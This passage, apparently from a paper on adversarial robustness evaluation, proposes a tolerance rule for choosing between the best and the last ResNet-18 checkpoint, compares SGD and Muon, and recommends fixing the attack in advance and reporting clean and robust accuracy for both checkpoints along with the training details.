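With 1,000 images and 10% of outcomes changing, a tolerance of 1 point is about one paired standard error. On the ResNet-18 scores from Yan and colleagues' main comparison, this rule keeps SGD's best checkpoint, because the last is 4.1 points less robust, and Muon's last checkpoint, because it is only 0.18 points less robust than its best. If robustness were measured with PGD-100 instead, Muon's last checkpoint would be 1.9 points behind and the rule would keep the earlier one, so the attack has to be fixed in advance. The tolerance can also lose up to a point of real robustness, so anyone who can't accept that loss should use more validation images and a smaller tolerance.

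Published results should give clean and robust accuracy for both the chosen and the last checkpoint, along with the attack, the learning-rate schedule, the epoch of the chosen checkpoint, and whether the weights are raw or averaged. The schedule matters because if a run stops one epoch after a learning-rate cut, as TRADES did, its last checkpoint is close to its peak and doesn't show what would happen with longer training. If accuracy varies a lot from epoch to epoch, the mean and standard deviation over the last five epochs are more informative than the final epoch alone.
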